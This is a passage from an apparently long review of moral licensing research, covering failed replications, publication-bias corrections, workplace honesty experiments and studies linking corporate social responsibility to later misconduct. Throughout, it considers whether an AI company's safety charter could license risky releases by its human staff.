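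How recent a good deed is may also matter. Conway and Peetz (2012) found that recalling recent good deeds led to licensing, while recalling ones from the distant past led to consistency. On that evidence, a charter should be most likely to license misconduct just after a company adopts it, and a founder who looks back on it ten years later should feel bound by it. But a company keeps producing new good deeds, such as this month's safety report or last week's donation, which would be recent enough to license misconduct.

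### Observers who excuse a good person

In Effron and Monin's experiments on observers, participants judged misdeeds that included sexual harassment. They were more forgiving if the harasser had previously worked to reduce drug use among teenagers, but not if he had campaigned against sexual harassment.

This is serious harm to another person, and *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* cites a case even closer to endangering strangers. People condemned a hit-and-run driver less if they knew that the driver had helped the homeless. Researchers can use such extreme examples because participants only read about them. Forgiving a driver in a story is easy, and it doesn't show that participants would themselves leave an injured pedestrian in the road after helping the homeless.

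It is still relevant to a company, because a test engineer who keeps quiet about a short test doesn't have to do anything dangerous either. The engineer may find this easier than the participants did, because the participants were judging harm that had already happened, while an unreleased model hasn't hurt anyone yet.

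## Replications and meta-analyses

A replication repeats an earlier experiment, usually with more participants, and a meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect. Early meta-analyses put the average effect of moral licensing at about 0.3, but most large replications found little or no effect. Later meta-analyses that correct for publication bias give estimates closer to the replication results. Researchers still disagree about whether licensing is mostly an artefact of small samples or a real effect that appears mainly when other people are watching.

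### The first replications and the first average

Irene Blanken and three colleagues started with the experiments in which Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin had people write about their own good traits. Those experiments had only 14 to 17 people per group. The first showed a medium-sized licensing effect, d = 0.62, but its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) ran from −0.11 to 1.35, so the result was also compatible with no licensing.

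For *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken's group asked 105 students in the Netherlands to pledge money to charity and another 150 to decide how much to run the filters at an imaginary factory. They then gave both choices to 940 Americans online. People who wrote about their good traits did not behave worse than people who wrote a story with neutral words in any of the three studies. The average effect across these studies and the two original studies was 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

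The online study deserves the most weight. Blanken's group chose student samples just large enough to detect an effect as big as the original one. The first student study, with about 35 people per group, had only a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, while the online study had a chance of about 97%. But 44% of the online participants didn't follow the writing instructions, for example because they wrote about someone else. The study found no licensing even when they were excluded. Blanken's group concluded that this writing task is unlikely to make people feel licensed, so the failed replications are stronger evidence against the task than against licensing in general.

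The meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues, with its average effect of 0.31, appeared a year later. It implied that experiments on licensing needed many more participants. The number depends on statistical power, which is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

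A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 ensures that 80% of experiments reach significance. (A standard error is the typical amount by which a study's result would vary by chance from one sample to the next.) For d = 0.31, the formula gives 163 people per group, or about 165 after a small technical correction. The pooled experiments typically had about 40 per group, which gives a power of only about 28%, so most of them should have failed to find the effect even if its true size was 0.31.

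### Larger tests from 2016 to 2019

The most successful replication came from *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), in which many laboratories repeated the same set of experiments to see whether the quality of student participants changes over a semester. The set included Monin and Miller's first study, with the sexist statements and the cement job. Licensing appeared again among the 3,134 participants, but Ferguson and colleagues put the effect size at 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

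If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had rejected the sexist statements would favour men more strongly about 73% of the time with an effect of 0.87, and about 54% of the time with an effect of 0.15. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The smaller effect is still more than four standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is the best single piece of evidence that licensing exists, although participants only gave an opinion about an imaginary job.

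Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, pooled 106 effects and found an average effect size of 0.32, almost the same as Blanken and colleagues' estimate. The effect seemed to depend on culture, with licensing in North America and Western Europe but consistency in Southeast Asia. They calculated that 4,531 unpublished null studies would be needed to make their overall result non-significant, and concluded that publication bias could not explain it.

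That calculation assumes that the unpublished studies would average out to zero. But if licensing doesn't exist and journals publish only the studies that found it by chance, the unpublished studies would average below zero, because the positive ones are missing. It would then take far fewer of them to cancel out the published result.

The claim that buying green products makes people dishonest held up less well in replications. *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová, 2019) reports three experiments with 1,274 participants in all. Each used a different task in which people could cheat for money, and none showed licensing. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (Urban, Braun Kohlová and Bahník, 2020) reports a web experiment with 1,765 participants that tested whether one green act licenses people to skip another.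 Recalling past green behaviour did not reduce participants' support for a green energy policy.

### Correcting for publication bias

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to explain why the meta-analyses and the large replications disagreed. They first checked Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's data and found serious errors. One of Mazar and Zhong's results appeared twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5 instead of about 0.53. These effects were too large because the original paper had reported standard errors as standard deviations. Most of the Southeast Asian results came from the same participants answering several questions, which left only one independent study from the region and very little support for a reversal there. After these and other corrections, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

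Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first method, called PET-PEESE, looks at how results change with the size of the study. Without publication bias, small studies should give more scattered results than large ones but the same average. If small studies show larger effects, the likely reason is that small studies with weak results never reached print. The method draws a line through the results and extends it to an imaginary study so large that its standard error is zero. For moral licensing, the line was

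expected effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

A study with 40 people per group has a standard error of about 0.22, so the line predicts an effect of 0.25. With 500 people per group, the standard error is about 0.06 and the predicted effect falls to 0.04. The corrected estimate, the line's value at a standard error of zero, is −0.05, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.16.

The second method, a selection model, estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published than significant ones, and corrects the average effect for the missing studies. Suppose that 30 published studies have significant results averaging 0.5 and ten have non-significant results averaging 0.1, which gives an overall average of 0.4. If a non-significant study is a quarter as likely to be published as a significant one, those ten represent about 40, and the average falls to (30 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1) / 70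 = 0.27. For Kuper and Bott's actual data, the corrected effect was 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. An experiment needs about 485 people per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.18.

PET-PEESE suggests that the licensing effect is about zero, while the selection model suggests that it is small but real. PET-PEESE can correct too much, especially when researchers have used questionable practices such as dropping inconvenient conditions. It would also mislead if researchers had used smaller samples for effects they knew would be large, though Kuper and Bott think this unlikely because nobody could predict when licensing would be strong. The selection model may correct too little because it assumed that journals favour results that pass the usual significance test, whereas licensing researchers have often treated near misses as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold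 to allow for this, in an analysis they describe as exploratory, the estimate dropped to about 0.05 or lower.

True effects between 0.06 and 0.16 fit both methods, and the result from *Many Labs 3* falls in that range. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology, and economics* (2022), a survey of more than 68,000 meta-analyses, puts the average bias in psychology at 0.13. Subtracting that from Kuper and Bott's uncorrected 0.27 leaves 0.14, also within that range. This is only a rough check, since the bias in one literature can be much larger or smaller than average.

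There is reason not to rely too heavily on any correction. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication by many laboratories. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large as the replications did. None of the corrections tried, including both of Kuper and Bott's methods, brought the meta-analyses much closer to the replications. One explanation is that a correction has to estimate the missing studies from the same small set of published ones. For moral licensing, then, a large replication with preregistered methods and analysis (committed to beforehand) is better evidence than a corrected average of small studies.

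### New tests of prejudice

Daniel Effron, who helped develop the theory of moral licensing, co-wrote the study in which endorsing Barack Obama licensed some people to favour white people. One of the study's experiments had 84 participants, which gave it only a 41% chance of detecting a typical licensing effect. *Moral Credentials and the 2020 Democratic Presidential Primary*, a later paper by Giurge, Lin and Effron, is one of the largest tests of the theory. It tested the same idea for gender in two preregistered experiments with 2,143 and 2,228 participants.

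In the first experiment, Democrats either chose between a female Democrat and Donald Trump for president, chose between a male Democrat and Trump, or made no choice. They then answered Monin and Miller's question about the cement job. People who had endorsed a woman were no more likely to favour a man for the job than people who had endorsed a man, and slightly less likely to do so than people who hadn't endorsed anyone (d = −0.12). Having Trump as the opponent may have prevented licensing, so the second experiment replaced him with either a Republican who opposed him or an independent. Licensing did not appear there either.

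Giurge and colleagues criticize the theory for not specifying which good deeds count as a license. Voting for a woman, for example, may not feel like proof that one isn't sexist. That could be true, but it makes licensing hard to refute, because any failed experiment can be attributed to the wrong choice of good deed. Similarly, the theory doesn't predict whether an AI company's charter will make its founders feel licensed.

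Xiao and colleagues' replication of Monin and Miller's second study had an even stronger safeguard against selective reporting, because reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. With 932 online participants, the licensing effect for race was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on whom the researchers excluded. For gender it was between −0.38 and −0.50, a sizeable effect in the opposite direction, toward consistency. In the editor's verdict, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, Chambers (2024) called this a "resounding non-replication".

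One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, suggested that the meaning of the good deed may have changed. Twenty years earlier, participants might have felt they were choosing the best applicant even though she was a woman, whereas now they might feel they are choosing her because she is one. If he is right, how much license a deed gives depends on how people see it at the time. A safety charter might then give less license once every large AI company has a safety policy, because having one would no longer seem special. This is speculation, because nobody measured how participants in the original study saw their choice.

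### Harmful acts and withheld kindness

Ferguson and colleagues object that the first two meta-analyses included only experiments whose authors had predicted licensing. This excluded experiments that ran the same kind of test but whose authors had predicted that people would behave better after a good deed. They include many "foot-in-the-door" studies, in which researchers ask for a small favour and then a larger one. Leaving these out probably made licensing look more common than it is.

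Their own meta-analysis covers 217 effects and 31,242 participants. Licensing was reliable only when researchers later measured bad behaviour, such as cheating or expressing prejudice, where the average effect was 0.25. When they measured good behaviour, such as giving to charity, a previous good deed did not reliably reduce it. Consistency was reliable only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others, where the effect was larger, at 0.44.

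This matters for risk-taking because releasing a dangerous AI model is a harmful act, unlike refusing to donate. Evidence that people give just as much to charity after a good deed is therefore only weak evidence that licensing won't affect a company's safety decisions. Rotella and colleagues estimate the average licensing effect in Ferguson's data at 0.11 once the foot-in-the-door studies are excluded, though this may be too low for harmful acts. Detecting an effect of 0.11 with 80% power would take about 1,300 people per group.

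There are good reasons not to use 0.25 instead. Cheating and prejudice are both harmful, yet Urban, Giurge and Xiao found no licensing in large experiments on them, and *Many Labs 3* found an effect of only 0.15. Nobody randomly assigned experiments to measure good or bad behaviour, so the two sets may also differ in other ways, such as sample size or the kind of good deed. It also isn't obvious which set a shortened safety test belongs in. An outsider may see it as exposing the public to danger, while the manager who approves it may see it as doing a little less good, and we can't determine from the meta-analysis whose description matters.

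The foot-in-the-door results suggest that a company could become more cooperative and more reckless at the same time. Suppose an AI company agrees to publish a summary of its safety tests, and outside researchers then ask to run some tests themselves. As in a foot-in-the-door study, the company may be more likely to agree because it agreed to the first request. But the same record of cooperation could also make a manager more comfortable with an early release, and an observer who counted only the company's voluntary commitments would miss that effect.

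A second meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues covers what people do after behaving badly. People reliably made up for it only in studies that measured good deeds, where the average effect was 0.27. If this carries over to companies, a company that has released a harmful product may be more likely to fund a good cause than to take fewer risks with its next product.

### A random sample of experiments

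Replicators usually choose famous studies, which may be more or less reliable than the rest. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing experiments at random. They started with 224 articles and kept the roughly 110 experiments, from 53 papers, that tested licensing and could be run online. Twenty-two doctoral students each re-ran one experiment, with another student checking the work. Some experiments were expected to show licensing in one condition but not in another, so the replications cover 25 findings.

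| Result | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% amounts to two findings, one of them only marginally significant. The other, the tax study by Berger and colleagues, was a clear success. Five replications showed consistency, all in experiments on charitable giving or the environment.

The original success rate looks too high. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the median original study had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, but only an 11% chance of detecting one as large as the replication found. If the replications are closer to the truth, far fewer than 73% of the original studies should have found licensing. Either many failed experiments stayed unpublished, or researchers tried different analyses until one showed licensing.

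The audit's results fit a very small licensing effect about as well as no effect. If a typical original study had 40 people per group, its replication, at two and a half times the size, had 100. With a true effect of 0.31, about 59% of such replications would show significant licensing, so the audit is strong evidence against an effect of that size. With a true effect of 0.11, only about 12% would, which is close to the 8% that the students found.

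The five cases of consistency are harder to explain by chance. If the true effect were zero everywhere, about one of the 25 replications should have been significant by chance, in either direction. A small licensing effect would make significant consistency even rarer. So some of the good deeds in these experiments probably encouraged further good conduct, at least when the next choice was about giving or the environment. These are mostly the kinds of behaviour for which Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable licensing, so the two results are broadly compatible.

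Random sampling has drawbacks too. A careless experiment counts as much as a careful one, and some materials were dated, including statements about race from 2011 that people may now read differently. But the most important limitation is that every replication took place online, where participants usually sit alone at a screen.

### Does licensing need an audience?

Rotella and colleagues believe that licensing depends on reputation. If so, it should weaken or disappear when nobody is watching, which would explain why so many replications fail. They pooled 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the experiments by how closely others observed the participants. In the most closely observed experiments, participants answered the experimenter directly or got feedback on their responses. In the least observed, they were alone in a laboratory or online.

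Before correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.65 when participants were explicitly observed, 0.27 when others were present but not directly watching, and 0.13 when nobody was watching. In-person experiments had an average effect of 0.30, compared with 0.07 for online ones. But publication bias was severe across the full set of experiments. Published experiments averaged 0.26 and unpublished ones 0.02, and the corrected average for all experiments was −0.08.

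Rotella and colleagues base their case mainly on the corrected results for each setting, which they obtained by combining 36 statistical models and giving more weight to those that fit the data better. They report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, the ratio of how likely the data are if an effect exists to how likely they are if it doesn't. When participants were explicitly observed, the corrected effect was 0.51 and the Bayes factor was 9.14, so the data were about nine times as likely if licensing exists. When participants were unobserved, the corrected effect was approximately zero. The abstract gives a Bayes factor of 0.11 for this group, which is moderate evidence against licensing, but the results section gives 0.36, which is weak evidence.

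If Rotella and colleagues are right, the audit tested the wrong conditions, and licensing could be a serious problem inside companies. A decision to release an AI model is usually made in front of colleagues and board members who know the company's record. Rotella and colleagues advise experimenters to keep the same audience for the good deed and the later choice, and in companies the audience mostly stays the same anyway. However, the observers in these experiments were generally strangers. A manager has to keep working with colleagues who may remember a reckless decision for years, which could make her more careful.

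The evidence for licensing in front of an audience is thin. The estimate of 0.51, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.79, comes from 11 effects and 546 people, or about 50 people per effect and 25 per group. With groups that small, a difference has to be about 0.57 to be significant, so publication bias alone could produce a high average. Rotella and colleagues found only weak signs of such bias, but it is hard to detect in so few effects. When they varied their starting assumptions, the corrected effect ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and the Bayes factor ranged from 0.73, which slightly favours no effect, to almost 19.

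An audience also can't account for most of the original findings. Only 11 of the roughly 120 effects that Rotella and colleagues could classify came from experiments with explicit observation. Most of the others came from participants who were alone or merely had others nearby, and in both cases the corrected effect was about zero. Running a study online can explain a failed replication only if the original participants had some kind of audience. If they were also unobserved, small samples and publication bias are better explanations.

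Licensing was no stronger when the later act was morally ambiguous, although the credentials account predicts it should be. This weakens the case that vague safety promises license more misconduct than precise ones, but coders rated the ambiguity, and participants may have seen the same acts differently. Before correction, there were also small effects when people only imagined or intended a good deed. These cases are the most similar to a charter that is still mostly a promise, but the overall average effect in the same literature vanished after correction.

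Rotella and colleagues compared existing experiments, so the observed and unobserved ones may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. A new experiment could test the effect of observation directly by randomly assigning people to do a good deed or a neutral task, either alone or in front of someone who also sees their next choice. If the licensing effect is 0.51 with an audience and zero without one, about 120 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. If the effect with an audience is only 0.22, each group would need about 650.

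## Experiments and surveys in workplaces

Researchers can observe real misconduct by hiring people and secretly checking whether they do their jobs. Several have done this while varying what the workers read about their employer's good works. These experiments are closer to life in a mission-bound company than those in which people rate applicants for an imaginary job, because the workers have an employer and can cheat it out of money. In the best-known experiment, reading about the good works made more workers cheat, but in later ones it seems to have made workers more honest.

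### Cheating a charitable employer

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, to transcribe images. They paid part of the wage in advance to make cheating tempting. Workers could cheat by keeping the money without finishing the job or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some workers read that the employer donated to UNICEF's education programmes, a form of corporate social responsibility (CSR), which means voluntary good works beyond what the law requires. When List and Momeni introduced the donation, 24% more workers cheated.

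The 24% increase is relative, not a rise of 24 percentage points. If 20% of workers cheat anyway, it brings the share to about 25%. That would be an effect size of roughly 0.15, the same as *Many Labs 3* found for the cement job. The effect is modest, but the misconduct was real, and the workers didn't know they were in a study.

List and Momeni's published paper reports more than 1,500 workers. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* reports more than 3,000 workers and a 20% increase in cheating, probably because it describes an earlier draft. The published figures are preferable, but the details of the different messages come from accounts of the earlier version and may have changed since.

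Cheating was most common when the message gave workers some credit for the donation by saying the employer donated "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project" (Burbano and Chiles, 2018, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*). According to Chicago Booth, this framing increased the number of cheaters by 30%. Without that phrase, the message had no statistically significant effect, though it may still have had some. This pattern fits moral licensing, since a good deed should license people to misbehave only if they can take credit for it. On this evidence, an AI company that tells its staff "you are making the world safer" is more likely to lead them to misbehave than one that says "this company tests its models carefully".

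In another experiment, List and Momeni cut wages and gave the money to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage, and by 53% when they redirected 29%. Licensing could explain this, because a larger donation is a better deed. But workers also earned less when the donation was larger, and some may have cheated in retaliation.

Workers may also behave worse because they distrust a charitable employer. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier asked 3,000 temporary workers to write slogans for a company, then offered them the chance to write more. When the employer offered no donation, 61% wrote a second set, compared with 52% when it offered to give money to Doctors Without Borders. Meier argues that charity stops working once people see it as a marketing tool.

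A worker who slacks off because the donation looks like a trick is acting out of distrust, not moral licensing. Employees who think their company's charter is just public relations might likewise become careless without feeling virtuous. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking employees whether they believe in the charter. The charter should make believers behave worse if licensing is the cause, and cynics if distrust is.

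### Employers whose good works made workers more honest

Burbano and Chiles asked about 200 full-time employees in the US to imagine making market research calls for an eyeglasses company, and to say how likely they would be to report calls they hadn't made. In one version, the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold. In the other, it gave customers a second pair free. On average, the charity made no difference. But it made employees who thought the company was doing good less likely to say they would lie, and those who didn't think so more likely. This pattern fits distrust and is the opposite of what licensing predicts. However, the employees judged the company only after saying whether they would lie to it, so some may have criticized it to excuse their answer.

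Burbano and Chiles then hired 697 workers on Mechanical Turk to make five real calls. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew who had left the required voicemails. More than 60% of the workers lied about their calls at least once. Those working for the charitable company falsely reported 0.65 fewer voicemails on average, and signing an honour code reduced the number by 0.54. Working for the charitable company did not reduce false claims for bonuses, a more brazen lie because workers had to invent a customer's answers.

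In a larger experiment, Burbano and Chiles (2021, *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*) hired 3,907 workers to paste information into forms on five websites that the researchers secretly owned. Some workers read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to help the community and the environment. Of these, 18.8% skipped at least one form, compared with 22.0% of workers who read nothing about the employer's values. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the workers.

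That adjustment is flawed because it includes how long each worker spent on the job. Skipping forms saves time, so time spent is partly a result of the misconduct the experiment was meant to measure. The unadjusted difference is safer to use. By the usual calculation, it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 7.5 percentage points to a rise of about 1. A 24% increase like List and Momeni's would have been a rise of about 5 points, well outside that range. So this message either made workers more honest or made little difference.

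| Experiment | What the employer did | Effect on misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| List and Momeni, transcription | Gave to UNICEF on behalf of the workers | 30% more cheaters (earlier draft) |
| Burbano and Chiles, phone calls | Gave glasses to children in need | 0.65 fewer false reports out of five |
| Burbano and Chiles, website forms | Gave 5% of profits to good causes | 18.8% skipped a form, compared with 22.0% |

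The most likely reason for the conflicting results is who gets credit for the good deed. In Burbano and Chiles's experiments, the employer did the good deed and the workers had no part in it. They argue that such messages work by making workers feel they share the employer's values, so cheating the employer feels worse. But the experiments also differ in other ways, for example because List and Momeni paid workers in advance, which made it easy to take the money and leave. To find out whether credit explains the difference, researchers would have to use both kinds of message in the same job.

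Burbano and Chiles also warned some workers that the employer would check 5% of jobs for quality. The warning reduced misconduct, but among workers who had read it, the charity message made hardly any further difference. The researchers suspect that monitoring makes workers feel distrusted and therefore less inclined to share the employer's values. Among workers who read the warning, 72.3% agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78.1% of the rest.

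False bonus claims were least common among workers who read both the warning and the charity message, at 6.0%, compared with 10.7% among those who read neither, so the findings are not a reason to avoid oversight. But they do suggest that the effects of an inspiring charter and board oversight don't simply add up. If the board already checks every release, the charter may prevent little additional misconduct.

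### Managers under temptation

In *Bolstering Managers' Resistance to Temptation*, Beaudoin, Cianci and colleagues (2018) studied 112 managers with an average of 11 years' work experience. The managers imagined running a factory for a company that was about to go public and wanted low expenses to make its shares more attractive. They had to decide how much of $3.0 million in unfinished consulting work to record as an expense that year.

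Some managers had a reason to record more expenses that year. They had already qualified for the year's maximum bonus with $3.0 million to spare, and shifting expenses into that year would make the next year's bonus easier to earn. The company's finance chief didn't know about the spare money. Other managers had a guaranteed bonus and a finance chief who knew the figures. Within each group, some managers read that the company was known for socially responsible practices, such as buying only from environmentally friendly suppliers and auditing its treatment of workers.

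The tempted managers recorded $1.56 million on average, compared with about $0.70 million for the others. But temptation seemed to have less effect at the responsible company, where tempted managers recorded $1.41 million, compared with $1.78 million when the company's social record went unmentioned. This suggests consistency rather than licensing, but the evidence is weak. The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations and comes from only 53 managers, and the test of whether CSR mattered more under temptation narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051).

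Beaudoin and colleagues also measure something closer to loyalty than to honesty, because they treat a decision as more ethical if it serves the company rather than the manager's own bonus. An investor who bought the shares might disagree with that standard, since recording low expenses can make the company look more profitable than it is.

The difference between loyalty and honesty matters for a mission-bound AI company. If the company's charter makes the manager with the short safety test more loyal, she may stop padding her expenses because that would hurt a company she admires. But if the company needs to release its model before a rival does, the same loyalty could make her more willing to approve the release after four weeks. The experiments by List and Momeni and by Burbano and Chiles have the same limitation, because workers who cheat in them harm their employer, whereas an early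 release harms the public, at least at first, and may help the employer.

### Staff who believe in the mission

An employer's good works may encourage its staff to do good or license them to do less, depending on how meaningful they find their own work. Ong and colleagues, in *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, tested this idea in three studies. In the first, 152 working adults rated how socially responsible their employer was and how far they saw their work as a calling. They also reported how much they volunteered and said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to charity. People at more responsible organizations tended to give more time and money if they had a strong sense of calling, and less if they had a weak one. But generous people may choose responsible employers, so a survey can't show which caused which.

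The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 240 Mechanical Turk workers to read different texts. Some read about the recyclable packaging and disaster relief of Amazon, which runs Mechanical Turk, and others read about its success as a retailer. Each worker also read either a researcher's story about how Mechanical Turk workers had contributed to new discoveries or a fellow worker's story about the extra income. The researchers again asked how much of a possible $50 prize the workers would give to charity.

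| Story about the work | Donation after reading about retail success | Donation after reading about good works |
|---|---|---|
| It helps research | $11.26 | $16.29 |
| It brings in extra income | $13.83 | $11.40 |

In the third study, the supervisors of 215 employees rated how much each employee helped colleagues. Employees who thought their work mattered to other people were somewhat more helpful if they worked for a responsible employer. For the others, the employer's responsibility made no clear difference.

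The evidence for licensing is weaker than the evidence for consistency. None of the drops in generosity was statistically significant by itself. When Ong and colleagues pooled the three studies, the correlation between a responsible employer and generous behaviour was −0.08 among people who found little meaning in their work, with an interval from −0.159 to −0.001, which barely excludes zero. Among people who found their work meaningful, the correlation was 0.13. These correlations correspond to effect sizes of roughly 0.17 for licensing and 0.26 for consistency.

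This pattern fits Mullen and Monin's theme of identification. In an AI company, licensing may be more likely among staff whose work feels remote from the mission, such as engineers who maintain the billing system. Companies can attract people who believe in their mission by advertising it. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) found that advertising a job's social purpose brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay rise would. According to Chicago Booth, the people who took those jobs also worked faster and for longer hours. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) reports an experiment in which a message about charitable giving made workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others.

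These studies support the view that believers are less likely to slack off, but they didn't measure whether believers take fewer risks with other people's safety. A supervisor in Ong's third study would give a high rating to an engineer who gave up a weekend to help the team finish a release on time, even if the release were dangerous.

### Good deeds under pressure

When employees themselves do good at work, their later behaviour may depend on whether they did it willingly. Chicago Booth describes research by Sam Yam and three co-authors, published in 2017, on employees in China and the US who went beyond their formal duties, for example by helping a colleague catch up after an absence. Those who did so because of outside pressure, such as fear of criticism or of losing their jobs, felt more entitled afterwards. They then reported more misbehaviour, such as taking things from the office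 or making fun of a colleague. Employees who helped because they wanted to did not develop this sense of entitlement.

This complicates the idea that making a sacrifice to do good commits people to behaving well later. If someone stays late to help a colleague because the boss insisted, the sacrifice is weak evidence of what the helper values, and the helper may feel that the company owes them something. An AI company that makes every engineer fill in long safety forms could therefore make them resentful and entitled rather than careful. A founder who accepted a mission lock only because employees or regulators demanded it might react similarly, though Yam and his co-authors studied much smaller favours.

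Managers may be prone to something similar. In *When Ethical Leader Behavior Breaks Bad*, Lin, Ma and Johnson (2016) tracked leaders over several consecutive days in two studies. Leaders tended to be more abusive the day after they had behaved more ethically toward their staff. The researchers traced this partly to moral credits, which is licensing, and partly to mental fatigue, a separate mechanism. A manager who snaps at a test engineer after spending all day defending the safety budget may just be tired, and rest would help more than a reminder about complacency. The leaders also chose when to behave well, so other differences between their days could explain part of the pattern.

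Burbano and Chiles also found a hint of licensing among individuals. In their 2021 experiment, workers who reported volunteering and donating more often were three percentage points more likely to skip a form and four points more likely to claim a bonus falsely. The workers described their good deeds after the job, so those who cheated might have exaggerated them to feel better. To check this, the researchers surveyed the same people four months later under a different employer's name. About half replied, and the pattern held. This makes licensing more plausible, but a simpler explanation is that someone who lies about filling in a form may also lie about volunteering whenever anyone asks.

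### Wrongdoing on the company's behalf

A manager who approves an unsafe release usually does it for the company. Management researchers call this unethical pro-organizational behaviour. Another example is a salesperson who hides a product's faults from customers. In *Cleansing or licensing*, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied what employees do afterwards in a scenario-based laboratory study, an online experiment and two field studies.

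Their theory is that this kind of wrongdoing has two opposing effects. Employees feel guilty about doing something wrong, which leads to moral cleansing, but they also feel entitled because they have done the company a favour, which leads to licensing. The salesperson might be extra helpful to the next customer, or might take a long lunch because they feel the company owes them.

Corporate social responsibility seems to push employees to make up for wrongdoing on their company's behalf. In studies by Liao and colleagues, which largely supported this account, employees who saw their company as socially responsible felt more guilty and less entitled after such wrongdoing. They then gave more help to the people they served and misbehaved less at work. These findings are evidence against the idea that working for a virtuous company generally makes people feel entitled to misbehave.

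However, it doesn't show that CSR prevents the original wrongdoing. Suppose the manager releases a model too early, feels guilty and spends the next month helping customers use it safely. She feels she has made up for the decision, but the model is still out, and the people it might harm may not be customers. To learn whether a charter makes companies safer, we would also need to know whether her guilt makes her wait longer before the next release.

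### Structures that reassure people

A mission lock could make a company less safe by making people less willing to listen to warnings, even if nobody inside feels entitled to anything. The closest experiments concern discrimination. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser and colleagues, 2013) reports six experiments on "diversity structures", such as a company's diversity policy, training programme or award. White people and men judged companies with these structures to be fairer to minorities and women than companies without them, even when there was evidence of unfair treatment. They also took discrimination complaints against these companies less seriously and reacted more harshly to the people who made them.

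In an AI company, a safety committee or a benefit trust would correspond to the diversity structure, and an engineer's warning that a model needs more testing would correspond to the complaint. Directors, investors and journalists who hear the warning may assume that the committee has already dealt with it. The structure is similar to a moral credential, but it makes a company look trustworthy rather than a person. This effect doesn't require anyone to feel virtuous, so evidence that people rarely license themselves would not rule it out.

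The structures in these experiments were mostly signs of good intentions, whereas a trust that can replace directors has real power. The engineer can also take a warning to such a trust if management ignores it. But a safety warning is easier to dismiss than a complaint about a promotion already lost, because the harm it describes may never happen.

It can also be reasonable to worry less about a warning at a company with good safeguards. Suppose five out of ten safety warnings at an ordinary company are justified. At a company with an effective committee, which fixes most problems before anyone complains, it might be only two out of ten. A director there would be right to treat each warning as less likely to be true. But if the committee does nothing in practice, five out of ten are still justified, and a director who expects only two will dismiss warnings that should have stopped a release.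 Kaiser's participants mistakenly trusted the structure despite evidence that it wasn't working. Directors could avoid this by asking what the committee has changed or blocked before deciding how much its existence should reassure them.

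## Company records of social responsibility and later misconduct

Most of the workplace experiments measured harm to the employer. To find out whether companies with good records go on to harm the public, researchers compare ratings of large companies over several years. The ratings cover good works and, separately, "corporate social irresponsibility", which means harmful conduct such as pollution or unsafe products. Two studies found that companies with good records did more harm afterwards. But the studies did not randomly assign companies to do good works, so something other than moral licensing could explain the pattern.

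### Chief executives who display their morality

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) examined 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500, using records from 1996 to 2002. They chose companies whose chief executives had been the subject of at least ten press articles of about 1,000 words. Companies that had done more good works did more harm later, even after allowing for company size. In a university announcement with the same title, Nealon (2013) reports about one harmful action for every five good ones. This probably means that companies with five extra good works had, on average, one extra harmful act later. It doesn't mean the good works caused the harm.

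The link between social responsibility and later misconduct was stronger at companies whose chief executives made a show of their morality. Bouzzine and Lueg found no significant link where chief executives cared little about looking moral. The proposed explanation is that leaders who care about looking moral may not hold the values they display, and may use symbolic good works as a license for misconduct. If so, part of the effect may be ethics-washing rather than moral licensing, since a leader who never held the values would feel no guilt about violating them. Either way, a founder who often talks about safety in interviews would be riskier than one who rarely mentions it.

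A sample of 49 companies is small for that conclusion. With one observation per company, a correlation has to be at least about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If half the chief executives count as making a show of their morality, a correlation within that half has to be at least about 0.40. Small studies, like small laboratory experiments, tend to overestimate any effect they detect. Choosing chief executives who were often in the press could also affect the result, because journalists who follow a company closely will report more of both its good works and its scandals.

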